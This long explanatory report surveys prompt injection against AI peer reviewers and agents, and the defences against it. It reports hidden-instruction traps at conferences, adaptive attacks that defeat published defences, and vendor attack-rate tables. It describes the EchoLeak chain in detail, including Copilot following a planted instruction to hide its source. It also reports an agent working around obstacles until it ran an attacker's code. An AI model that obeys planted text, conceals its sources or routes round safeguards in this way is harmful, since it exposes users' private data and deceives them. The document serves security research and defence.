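The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. ICML deleted those reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the person reviewing on behalf of each paper's authors was among those caught. The evidence shows that these reviewers used a language model at some point, but not that it wrote everything they submitted.

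Many others probably escaped detection. In tests before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. The method was public for almost the entire review period, and a reviewer who knew about it could delete the phrases. Asking a second model to rephrase the review is less effective. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, more than 94% of marked reviews kept their mark after rephrasing.

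The trap depends on the same weakness that the preprint authors tried to exploit. If developers train models to ignore every instruction inside a document, the trap will stop working. So far, models seem to resist some requests more than others. Leading models usually added ICML's harmless phrases, while GPT-5.4 mostly ignored the request for praise. But the two tests differ in too many ways to support a firm conclusion.

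NeurIPS also hid instructions in its 2026 submissions to catch AI-written reviews, and these misled at least one human reviewer. *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer found the hidden text when he converted a paper to a Word document. He at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the text, but withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper. Auer argues that such traps treat reviewers as suspects and damage trust. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, says researchers there gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews pasted from AI tools.

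The NeurIPS phrases included "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write, so one such phrase would be weak evidence by itself. The organisers declined to discuss the details of their method.

### Defences against hidden text

An AI reviewer can read an image of each page instead of the text stored in the file. Keuper found that one text-recognition program missed white and tiny text when it worked from images but extracted both when given the PDF. Using images would also defeat the font trick, because the program would read only the harmless notice. But text recognition makes mistakes, and Murray found that it can read letters one shade away from white, which people cannot see. Using images also doesn't remove visible instructions from places that reviewers rarely read, such as the reference list.

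A reviewer who uses a commercial chatbot may not know how it reads a PDF. In Keuper's test, ChatGPT picked up the hidden text but Google's Gemini service did not. Yet Collu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer a question about text hidden in their PDFs.

Murray's PhantomLint compares passages extracted from a file with the same areas of the rendered page and reports any words that appear only in the file. It found the hidden instructions in all 26 test documents, which covered nine ways of hiding text, and its false-positive rate on a collection of 3,402 documents was about 0.092%. To save time and avoid false alarms, it compares only passages that resemble known instructions. The default list has ten phrases, so the tool could miss an instruction with unusual wording.

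Conferences can also leave the decision to people. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added an AI review to the human reviews of every paper but did not let the AI give a score. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose their use of language models and holds them responsible for the output. Without an AI score, hidden instructions have no rating to inflate, but they can still slant the comments that the decision-makers read. Making reviewers responsible helps only if they read the paper, and the 506 reviewers at ICML had already broken an explicit promise.

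### Visible text written to please an AI reviewer

All these checks look for something concealed or rely on a person to notice a bad review. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) raised AI review scores using only visible, ordinary academic prose. Their system could rewrite a paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and account of earlier work. It could rephrase the methods without changing their content, but could not alter the data, figures, equations or results. For up to eight rounds, it collected AI reviews, edited the paper in response to the criticisms, and kept the new version only if the next reviews were more favourable.

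Across more than 500 papers and three AI reviewers, the average score rose by 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. GPT-5-mini was the hardest reviewer to influence, but 58.4% of papers gained a point from it. The most effective edits changed how the paper presented its importance, especially by expanding the discussion or repositioning the work against earlier research. Polishing sentences and reformatting tables helped much less.

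The system was better at winning praise than at removing criticism. The reviewers saw greater strengths in 86% of rounds, but they also judged the weaknesses more severely in 32%. Extra praise could outweigh harsher criticism, since the reviewer judged the weaknesses more severely in 16% of the rounds that raised the overall score.

One paper's score from an AI reviewer rose from 3 to 6 after a rewrite that kept the same two datasets and five methods. The first review listed having only two datasets as a weakness. The new version called them "complementary data regimes", and the second review repeated that phrase as a strength. The new version also listed some limitations, which the second review criticised while dropping several of the original objections.

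Improving a paper is hard to distinguish from manipulating its reviewer. On a smaller set of papers, Claude Sonnet 4's scores rose by 1.53 points under the full system and by 0.90 under an agent that revised the papers repeatedly without trying to game the reviewer. Ordinary revision could therefore produce more than half of the gain, and some of the gain may reflect clearer writing that human reviewers would also reward. No conference rule forbids these edits, and a scan for hidden text cannot find them.

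Yang and colleagues propose testing AI reviewers before conferences rely on them, to check that a paper's score does not systematically rise when only its presentation changes. The models they tested failed, but did not ignore the science altogether. Scores for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, such as results from a single dataset, levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5, just below the 6 that ICLR counts as a borderline acceptance.

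## Defences tested against attackers who adapt

An agent that answers email has to read whatever strangers send, so developers have mostly tried to make that reading safe. They mark outside text, train the model to give it no authority, or add a second model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. With all of these defences, the main model still reads any outside text that isn't screened out. Inventors often report that almost no attack succeeds against their defences.

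Most reports that a defence works come from replaying a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences with methods chosen for each one. Most of the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Many of the paper's researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose products need defences of this kind.

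### How the attackers searched

In each attack, the attacker wrote a batch of candidate texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results, used the best ones to write the next batch and repeated this cycle. Nasr and colleagues automated it in three ways. Gradient methods use a model's internal numbers to calculate which changes in wording would help, but they are still unreliable on text. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the attacks, and training makes it more likely to write texts like those that scored well. A genetic search keeps a pool of promising attacks, uses a language model to generate variations and drops the weakest. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

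These attackers had large advantages: they could use unlimited computing power, they usually knew how the defence worked, and in the tests of detectors they saw the suspicion score for each attempt. Security researchers often make such assumptions to find out whether a defence can fail at all. Someone who attacks a stranger's AI assistant by email sees no scores and may never learn whether an attempt worked. The rates that Nasr and colleagues measured therefore show that a defence can fail, but not how often it will fail in use.

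### Why each defence failed

Marking is the easiest defence to add, because it changes only the text that the model receives. *Spotlighting* uses special marks to separate trusted from untrusted text. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the outside content, so that the model reads it last. Both are designed for attacks that distract the model from the user's task. The successful attacks instead presented the harmful action as a step required by that task, such as satisfying an access rule. Focusing the model more closely on the task may therefore make it more likely to take the harmful action.

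Some defences train the model itself to resist planted instructions. OpenAI's method of ranking instructions by source is one example, and Nasr and colleagues attacked two academic ones, *StruQ* and *MetaSecAlign*. StruQ trains a model to respond to text with a planted instruction as it would to the same text without one. MetaSecAlign trains it to prefer answers that serve the user over answers that obey the planted text. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that both systems take their planted instructions from templates or hand-written examples, so the model learns to resist attacks like those. The attack that beat StruQ imitated the operator's standing instructions, which exploits the confusion about roles that Ye and colleagues measured.

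A *classifier* is a separate model that checks incoming content or outgoing answers and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. Developers like classifiers because they can add one without retraining the main model. But many of the texts that got through read like routine office policy. A classifier that receives such a text out of context cannot determine whether the company really has that policy. A stricter classifier would block more genuine texts, and the classifiers in this study already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

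Two of the defences rely on a hidden test. *Data Sentinel* tells a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside content. If the model fails, it is probably following instructions in the content. *MELON* runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary the second time. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the instruction must have come from the content. An attacker who has read the MELON paper can write an instruction that applies only when the agent is not summarising, so the action does not recur in the second run and MELON misses the attack.

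| Defence | Method | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marking or repeating text | Above 95% |
| RPO (against harmful requests from users) | Optimised standing instructions | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (against harmful requests from users) | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% |
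| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Hidden test | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rows come from different tasks, so readers cannot use them to rank the defences. The difference between adaptive and fixed attacks is clearer. On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office and personal tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two marking defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

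### What a fixed list of attacks leaves out

Nasr and colleagues blame the gap on how researchers build and test defences. Researchers often design a defence around known attacks and then test it on attacks of the same kind, so a good score may mean only that the defence has learned to stop those attacks. Defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

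Automated search is a better test than fixed attacks, but it still misses weaknesses that people find. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the fixed attacks never succeeded, the genetic search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human competitors succeeded in all of them. The human figure counts a defence as broken if any one of several hundred people broke it, so it is a poor guide to what a typical attacker could do. It is more relevant to a popular product, which anyone can attack and where one successful attack can spread.

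Nasr and colleagues conclude that an experiment can show that a serious attempt to break a defence failed, but cannot prove that the defence is robust. On that view, an attack success rate depends as much on the attacker as on the defence, and a rate of 0% means little unless the developer explains who attacked the defence, for how long and with what knowledge.

A classifier can still stop crude and opportunistic attacks, such as the copied instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on public pages.

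### Anthropic's attack rates, with and without safeguards

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed attack rates for its Claude models, which show how much the same defences have improved in commercial products. In November 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each simulated environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone. The extension's original safeguards reduced that only to 7.6%, and a new set reduced it to 1.4%. As part of the defence, Anthropic trained Claude on simulated web pages with planted instructions and rewarded it for refusing to follow them. The rest was mainly classifiers that scan untrusted content and change Claude's behaviour when they detect an attack. Anthropic said even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

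According to VentureBeat, the system card for Opus 4.6 (a report that Anthropic publishes with each model) includes results for attacks on agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards.

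Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and its later card for Fable 5.1 continue the series. In the table, a scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded. All the models used extended reasoning.

| Test | Model | Scenarios broken, safeguards off | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Graphical interface, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
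| Graphical interface, 200 attempts each | Opus 5 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Graphical interface, 200 attempts each | Fable 5.1 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Browser, 10 attempts each | Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, 10 attempts each | Fable 5.1 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

In the graphical tests, the safeguards for Opus 4.8 and later are classifiers that inspect content before the model acts on it. They made almost no difference to the number of broken scenarios, so the improvement in those tests came from the models. The browser tests used a stronger set of safeguards called *auto mode*, which adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Attackers broke most of the browser scenarios when Opus 4.8 ran without auto mode, but with it the model was nearly as safe as Opus 5.

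More capable models do not necessarily resist attacks better. Anthropic ranks Mythos 5 above Opus 5 in several dangerous skills, yet without safeguards, attackers succeeded against it in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios, compared with 9 for the smaller Sonnet 5.

### Comparing developers

The best comparison across companies comes from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents. It worked with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers to build a benchmark from attacks that worked on more than one model. The version in the Opus 5 card has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks meant to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak data or send money.

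Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15 attempts. For Opus 4.8 the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark had the lowest attack success rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, almost the same as for GPT-5.5, and the rates for the two other versions of GPT-5.6 were 30.4% and 43.9%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some, so this difference is unlikely to have favoured Claude.

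Gray Swan later expanded the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. On that version, Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate of the other models, at 9.2%, and most of the rest fell between 24% and 53%. Opus 5's rate was more than double what the same model had on the earlier version. The procedure had changed slightly, since some requests now went to an older Claude model, but the new scenarios and attacks probably explain most of the increase.

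People wrote these attacks against other models and Gray Swan stored them, so a new model is tested against a fixed list, though a good one. Anthropic acknowledges that models that competitors attacked directly typically do worse, because the attacks fit them better, and it leaves those models out of the newer comparison. The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 measures how well attacks on other models carry over to it, whereas a determined attacker would start with those attacks and adapt them.

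Evidence on Google's newer Gemini 4 models is thinner. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but we would also expect this result if older attacks had stopped working and newer ones still worked.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, assumes that attempts are independent, but in the Opus 4.6 tests they were not. The reported success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With *p* = 0.178, the formula passes 78.6% at the eighth attempt, and by the 200th it gives a chance of about 1 in 100 quadrillion that every attempt has failed.

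This is probably because some scenarios are much harder than others. The later graphical tests used 14 scenarios, and 11 out of 14 is 78.6%. If Opus 4.6 also faced 14 scenarios, with three impossible to break and a 22.7% chance of success per attempt on the other 11, the average success rate would be 17.8% for a single attempt and would level off at 78.6% with repeated attempts. Real scenarios surely vary more, but the example reproduces both published figures.

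The correct way to calculate the success rate within *k* attempts is to work out 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* for each scenario, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and average the results. That average can never be higher than the result of applying the formula to the average *p*. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, single attempts from the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 3.1% of the time. This would imply a 38% success rate within 15 attempts if every attempt had the same chance of success, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

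If each of a hundred emails had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. When 2% is only the average, the chance is usually lower, because some of the emails go to scenarios where the attack never works. An attacker who can choose will avoid those scenarios. An adaptive attacker's later attempts should also be better than the first, which can push the true chance above 87%.

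### What a stronger attacker changes

Gray Swan also makes *Shade*, an automated attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. For Anthropic's coding tests, Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it against the new models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports results for two versions of Shade. The older version succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5. The newer one, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts on the same model and scenarios. Classifiers that screen incoming content reduced the newer version's success rate to 18.21%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

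Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because real attackers can't practise on the exact scenario they will face, and many failed attempts might give them away. That is a good reason not to read 91% as the risk to an ordinary user. But the older Shade had also practised on these scenarios, and its 2.68% result, which looked like evidence of a robust model, was due in large part to the weakness of the attacker.

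Fable 5.1 did better against the newer Shade, at 56.87% without the screening classifiers and 12.80% with them. When a classifier flags a request as possible hacking, the request goes to the older Opus 4.8, so that criminals can't use Fable 5.1's greater skills. About 64% of the requests in this test were rerouted this way, and every successful attack came from a response by Opus 4.8, which is weaker against prompt injection. None of the attacks succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests looked least like hacking, however, so the result doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks in the others.

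In a smaller study, *Adaptive Adversaries* (ICML 2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li tested the effect of several rounds by setting language models to attack one another in 21 scenarios. For up to 15 rounds, the attacker saw each response and could change its approach, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% of the time within 15. Some of that rise comes from repetition alone, since 15 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once 14% of the time. The study therefore shows that one round of testing is not enough, but it is weaker evidence that the attackers learned.

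Average attack success rates can hide weak spots. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5.4. The samples were small, but the 95% confidence intervals (36% to 80% and 1% to 30%) don't overlap. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a developer who tests with a single attacker will miss many weaknesses.

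### Training on more attacks

A developer who finds new attacks can train the next model on them, but He and colleagues found that a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defence. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small open model Qwen3-4B in 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

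He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on. In the worst case, attackers took over the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%. The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the three other combinations of model and training method.

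The evidence for that pattern is weak. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the main result is 19 tasks versus 11, out of 40 that the researchers chose because simple attacks already worked on them. The two collections differ by only one or two tasks in each of the other three comparisons. The researchers also did not compare a small and a large sample from the same attacker, so the result does not show that adding attacks does harm.

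Their explanation is more convincing than the count. An automated attacker is rewarded for each success, so once it finds a trick that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, it repeats the trick everywhere. Both attackers had rules meant to force variety, but the rules measured wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick, but not necessarily others.

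To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies for each attacker. They scored each list from 0 to 1 on how well it explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising early in its run. The researchers' own attacker, PIPETTE, earned an extra reward for successes that the existing list could not explain, and reached about 0.60.

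Training can also make an agent safe by making it abandon tasks, which attack rates alone do not reveal. After a small Llama model was trained by a common method, copying recorded examples of good behaviour, the share of ordinary tasks it completed with no attacker present fell from 40% to about 16%. PIPETTE's training method corrects individual words and actions as well as scoring the final result. Qwen3-4B trained this way completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before (65%, up from 62%).

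Attackers with about 250 attempts per task still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks against models trained with PIPETTE. The twelve earlier defences did much worse against Nasr and colleagues. But PIPETTE's inventors ran this test themselves, using a small language model to write the attacks, and nobody has yet tested PIPETTE in a public competition.

### What zero successes can show

The best result in Anthropic's series is for Opus 5 with auto mode, which had no broken scenarios out of 129. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were breakable, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 129 would be about 5% (0.977^129). The result therefore rules out a breakable share above about 2.3% with 95% confidence, but not one of 1% or 2%.

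The number of scenarios is the safer basis for this bound because attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, as the Opus 4.6 figures suggest. Treating the 1,290 attempts as independent would make the bound ten times lower.

Even the 2.3% applies only to scenarios drawn at random from the kind in the test. An attacker searches for scenarios where the defence fails, and can put one on a public page and use it against every visitor whose agent reads it. If the defence fails in 1% of situations, a user is fairly safe on random pages but not on a page written by someone who has spent a week looking for that 1%.

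### Agents in everyday use

Auto mode has since had such a test. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most plans of Claude Code, its coding agent, and classifiers replaced many requests for user approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes internal tests and attacks by outside specialists before the change. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying at a conference, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack."

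Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that an outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and got an attack success rate of 0.00%. Later in August, an attack designed by the security researcher Johann Rehberger succeeded against Claude Code with Opus 5 in roughly 60–80% of a small number of runs.

Both results can be right. Zero in 72 is consistent with up to about 4% of scenarios being breakable, and Rehberger needed only one of those. Most defences also look for instructions to do harm, and his page contained none. The user asked for a summary, the page put ordinary technical obstacles in the way, and the agent found its own way around them until it ran his code. The classifier for incoming content had no planted command to detect, and each step looked like normal troubleshooting to the classifier for the agent's actions. Willison adds that in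 a few cases auto mode stopped the agent from shutting down the harmful code once it was running.

A researcher who publishes as veganmosfet had reported similar attacks in July. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026), the user asked for a summary of a software project that contained only a short description file, and the agent could run untrusted code without asking. Fable 5 inspected the code carefully and refused to run it in two of the ten trials, Anthropic's safety classifiers reacted in four, and neither happened in at least four. The older Opus 4.8 had run the code more reliably. A week later, veganmosfet reported that a version of the attack also worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent. Both agents ran in a mode that skips requests for approval, so the attacks weren't tested with a user who reads and answers each request.

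These are small trials by skilled people who wanted to succeed, and neither researcher reports that criminals have used the attacks. But the trials show that the low rates in the system cards don't hold against an attacker who designs a task around the agent's habits. Veganmosfet advises users to have a person oversee their agents and to run them in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. An agent in a sandbox with no private data and no network connection could have run the same code and done little harm.

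## The EchoLeak email, and designs that separate instructions from data

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal an organisation's private data by emailing one of its employees, even if the employee never opened the message. The attack targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it before the details became public on 11 June 2025. It is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

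### How the email got data out

Outsiders can get text to Copilot by emailing an employee who uses it. When the employee asks a question, Copilot searches their mailbox and files for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the Aim researchers got this search to pick their email. They assumed that the system splits a long email into passages and compares each one with the question, so they wrote a long email with headings on common workplace subjects, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions under each heading. If an employee asked about leave, Copilot would add those instructions to the model's input along with the company's own documents.

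The instructions told Copilot to find the most sensitive information in its input and put it into a web address in the answer. The address led to the attacker's server, which would record the information as soon as anything requested that address. Microsoft had several safeguards against this, and each failed for a different reason.

A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions. The email got past it because the researchers wrote it as if to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, which made it look like ordinary office mail.

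Copilot also had a filter that removed external links from its answers. Chatbots format their answers in Markdown, a notation with more than one way to write a link, and the filter caught the usual way but missed a less common one. The employee would still have had to click the link, but browsers load images automatically, so the researchers had Copilot produce an image instead.

The browser loaded images only from a list of approved addresses, a safeguard called a content security policy. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many Microsoft services were. One of them, part of Microsoft Teams, would fetch any address it was given. The browser made a permitted request to that service, which passed the stolen data on to the attacker's server.

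Finally, Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which might have alerted the employee to a strange email. But the email included an instruction not to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed the instruction.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft also said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI system in production. That description is somewhat exaggerated, because the attack was a demonstration that harmed no known customer, but it did work on a product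 that thousands of businesses use.

After that fix, Microsoft disclosed another command-injection flaw in 2026 that could let an outsider obtain information from Copilot. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when it published the notice.

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Copilot had all three: the employee's files, a stranger's email and the image address. The theft fails if any one of them is missing, even if the model follows the planted instructions, so a designer can make an agent safer without making its model impossible to fool.

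One of the conditions, however, is easy to miss. Data could leave through Copilot's chat window, which loaded images automatically. A designer who went through Copilot's list of tools might have concluded that it had no way to send anything out, since, as Reddy and Gujral point out, it could not send email.

Willison had collected dozens of similar attacks on products from OpenAI, Google, Slack and others. The companies usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data left. That protects one product, but users who connect tools from several suppliers can recreate the dangerous combination. Sometimes a single tool provides all of it. One connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could read public comments, open private projects and publish proposed changes.

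Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes files or makes payments. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

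Meta gives the example of an assistant that manages someone's inbox. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, or keep it away from real private data. The developer could also let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each choice blocks the theft but removes part of what people want from an email assistant. An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it might search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

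The rule builds on *least privilege*, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs. Reddy and Gujral apply it to what Copilot retrieves. They suggest that by default an assistant should answer questions about internal matters only from internal sources, and use outside email only when the user asks for it. The EchoLeak email would then never have entered the same input as the company's documents. The drawback is that an employee who asks about a project gets an answer that omits the client's email from yesterday.

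Least privilege also limits the damage from agents that run code. The security company Sophos describes how OpenClaw, an agent program, can run each session's tools in a separate container with restricted access to files and other programs. Users have to turn this on, and OpenClaw's documentation warns that the container is not a perfect barrier.

### How CaMeL works

Many useful tasks need all three properties. To send a colleague a document he asked for, for example, an assistant must read notes that other people wrote, open private files and send an email. In 2023 Willison proposed using two language models for such tasks. A *privileged* model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted content. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results only by label, without seeing what they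 contain.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design and published a system called CaMeL in 2025 to close it. Willison (2025) explains the gap using their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and a line planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the plan as written and sends the document to the attacker.

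CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fixes which tools the assistant will use and in what order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When a step requires someone to make sense of untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which must return a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
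4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, calls these tags *capabilities*. A value computed from other values inherits their history, so an address found in the notes counts as untrusted if the notes do.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tags and allows or denies the action.

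Suppose the policy for sending a document is that the recipient must be someone who may read it. The same program then runs like this on honest notes and on notes with a planted address:

| Step | Honest notes | Notes with a planted address |
|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting notes | Returns the notes | Returns the notes, including the planted line |
| Extract the document's name | The right name | The right name |
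| Extract Bob's address | Bob's address, tagged as coming from the notes | The attacker's address, tagged as coming from the notes |
| Fetch the document | The document, tagged with its permitted readers | The same |
| Check the policy and send | Bob is a permitted reader, so the email goes out | The address belongs to no permitted reader, so the interpreter stops or asks the user |

The document isn't sent even though the planted line fools the quarantined model, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack. The interpreter checks who may read the document, not whether the notes are genuine, so it would also block a harmless email to Bob's new address.

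Security researchers call the two parts of this protection control flow and data flow. *Control flow* is which actions run, in what order and under what conditions. The privileged model fixes it before anyone opens the notes. *Data flow* is which values go into those actions, and its protection is only as good as the policies. If the planted line changed the document's name but not the address, Bob would receive the wrong document, and this policy would allow it as long as he had permission to read that document.

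CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that an attacker might trick a user into pasting harmful text, which the privileged model would read as part of the request. They also describe *side channels*, which leak information without breaking any policy. For example, if a program makes one web request for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can count the requests learns the number.

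Under CaMeL, the quarantined model could still have read the EchoLeak email alongside the company's files and written an answer containing the stolen data in an image address. CaMeL would have stopped the theft only if its designers had treated loading an image as an action that needs a policy check. The tags would then have shown that the address contained private data and was going to a stranger. If the designers had overlooked image loading, as Microsoft did, separating the two models would not have helped.

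### What the separation costs

*SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a newer defence, the SecureClaw system, on AgentDojo's simulated office and personal tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, while a few succeeded against SecureClaw. But with no attacker present, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

Nasr and colleagues showed that a score of zero against fixed attacks often means little. It means more here because rewording an attack doesn't affect a model that never reads it. An adaptive attacker has to find a badly written policy, a side channel or a goal that requires no forbidden action, and the benchmark doesn't test for any of these.

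How many tasks CaMeL completes depends heavily on the set-up. Tallam and Miller report a 67% completion rate for the original CaMeL, more than twice the rate in the later comparison, for which SecureClaw's developers had adapted the published code. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents working together, notes that someone must first add the exact output format to every tool's description. An ordinary agent can work out the format by looking at a tool's output, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for output it will never see. Without the added formats, the system does badly for reasons unrelated to security.

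CaMeL also uses more computing. For the median AgentDojo task, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as for an undefended agent. This overhead is probably a smaller obstacle than the tasks CaMeL can't finish.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Some tasks are hard to plan in advance. A user who says "do the jobs on my to-do list" is asking the agent to take instructions from a document. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls such tasks *data-dependent*, because the right actions depend on what the agent finds. By its count, they make up 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

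Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that lets the planning model use limited information from untrusted content. The model chooses one action at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text under a label and shows the model only the label. The planning model can send the text to a quarantined model with a question and restrict the answer to yes or no. For instance, a yes or no is enough to decide whether an email requests a meeting, and it is too short to contain an instruction. An attacker can still cause a wrong yes, which would put a false entry in the calendar.

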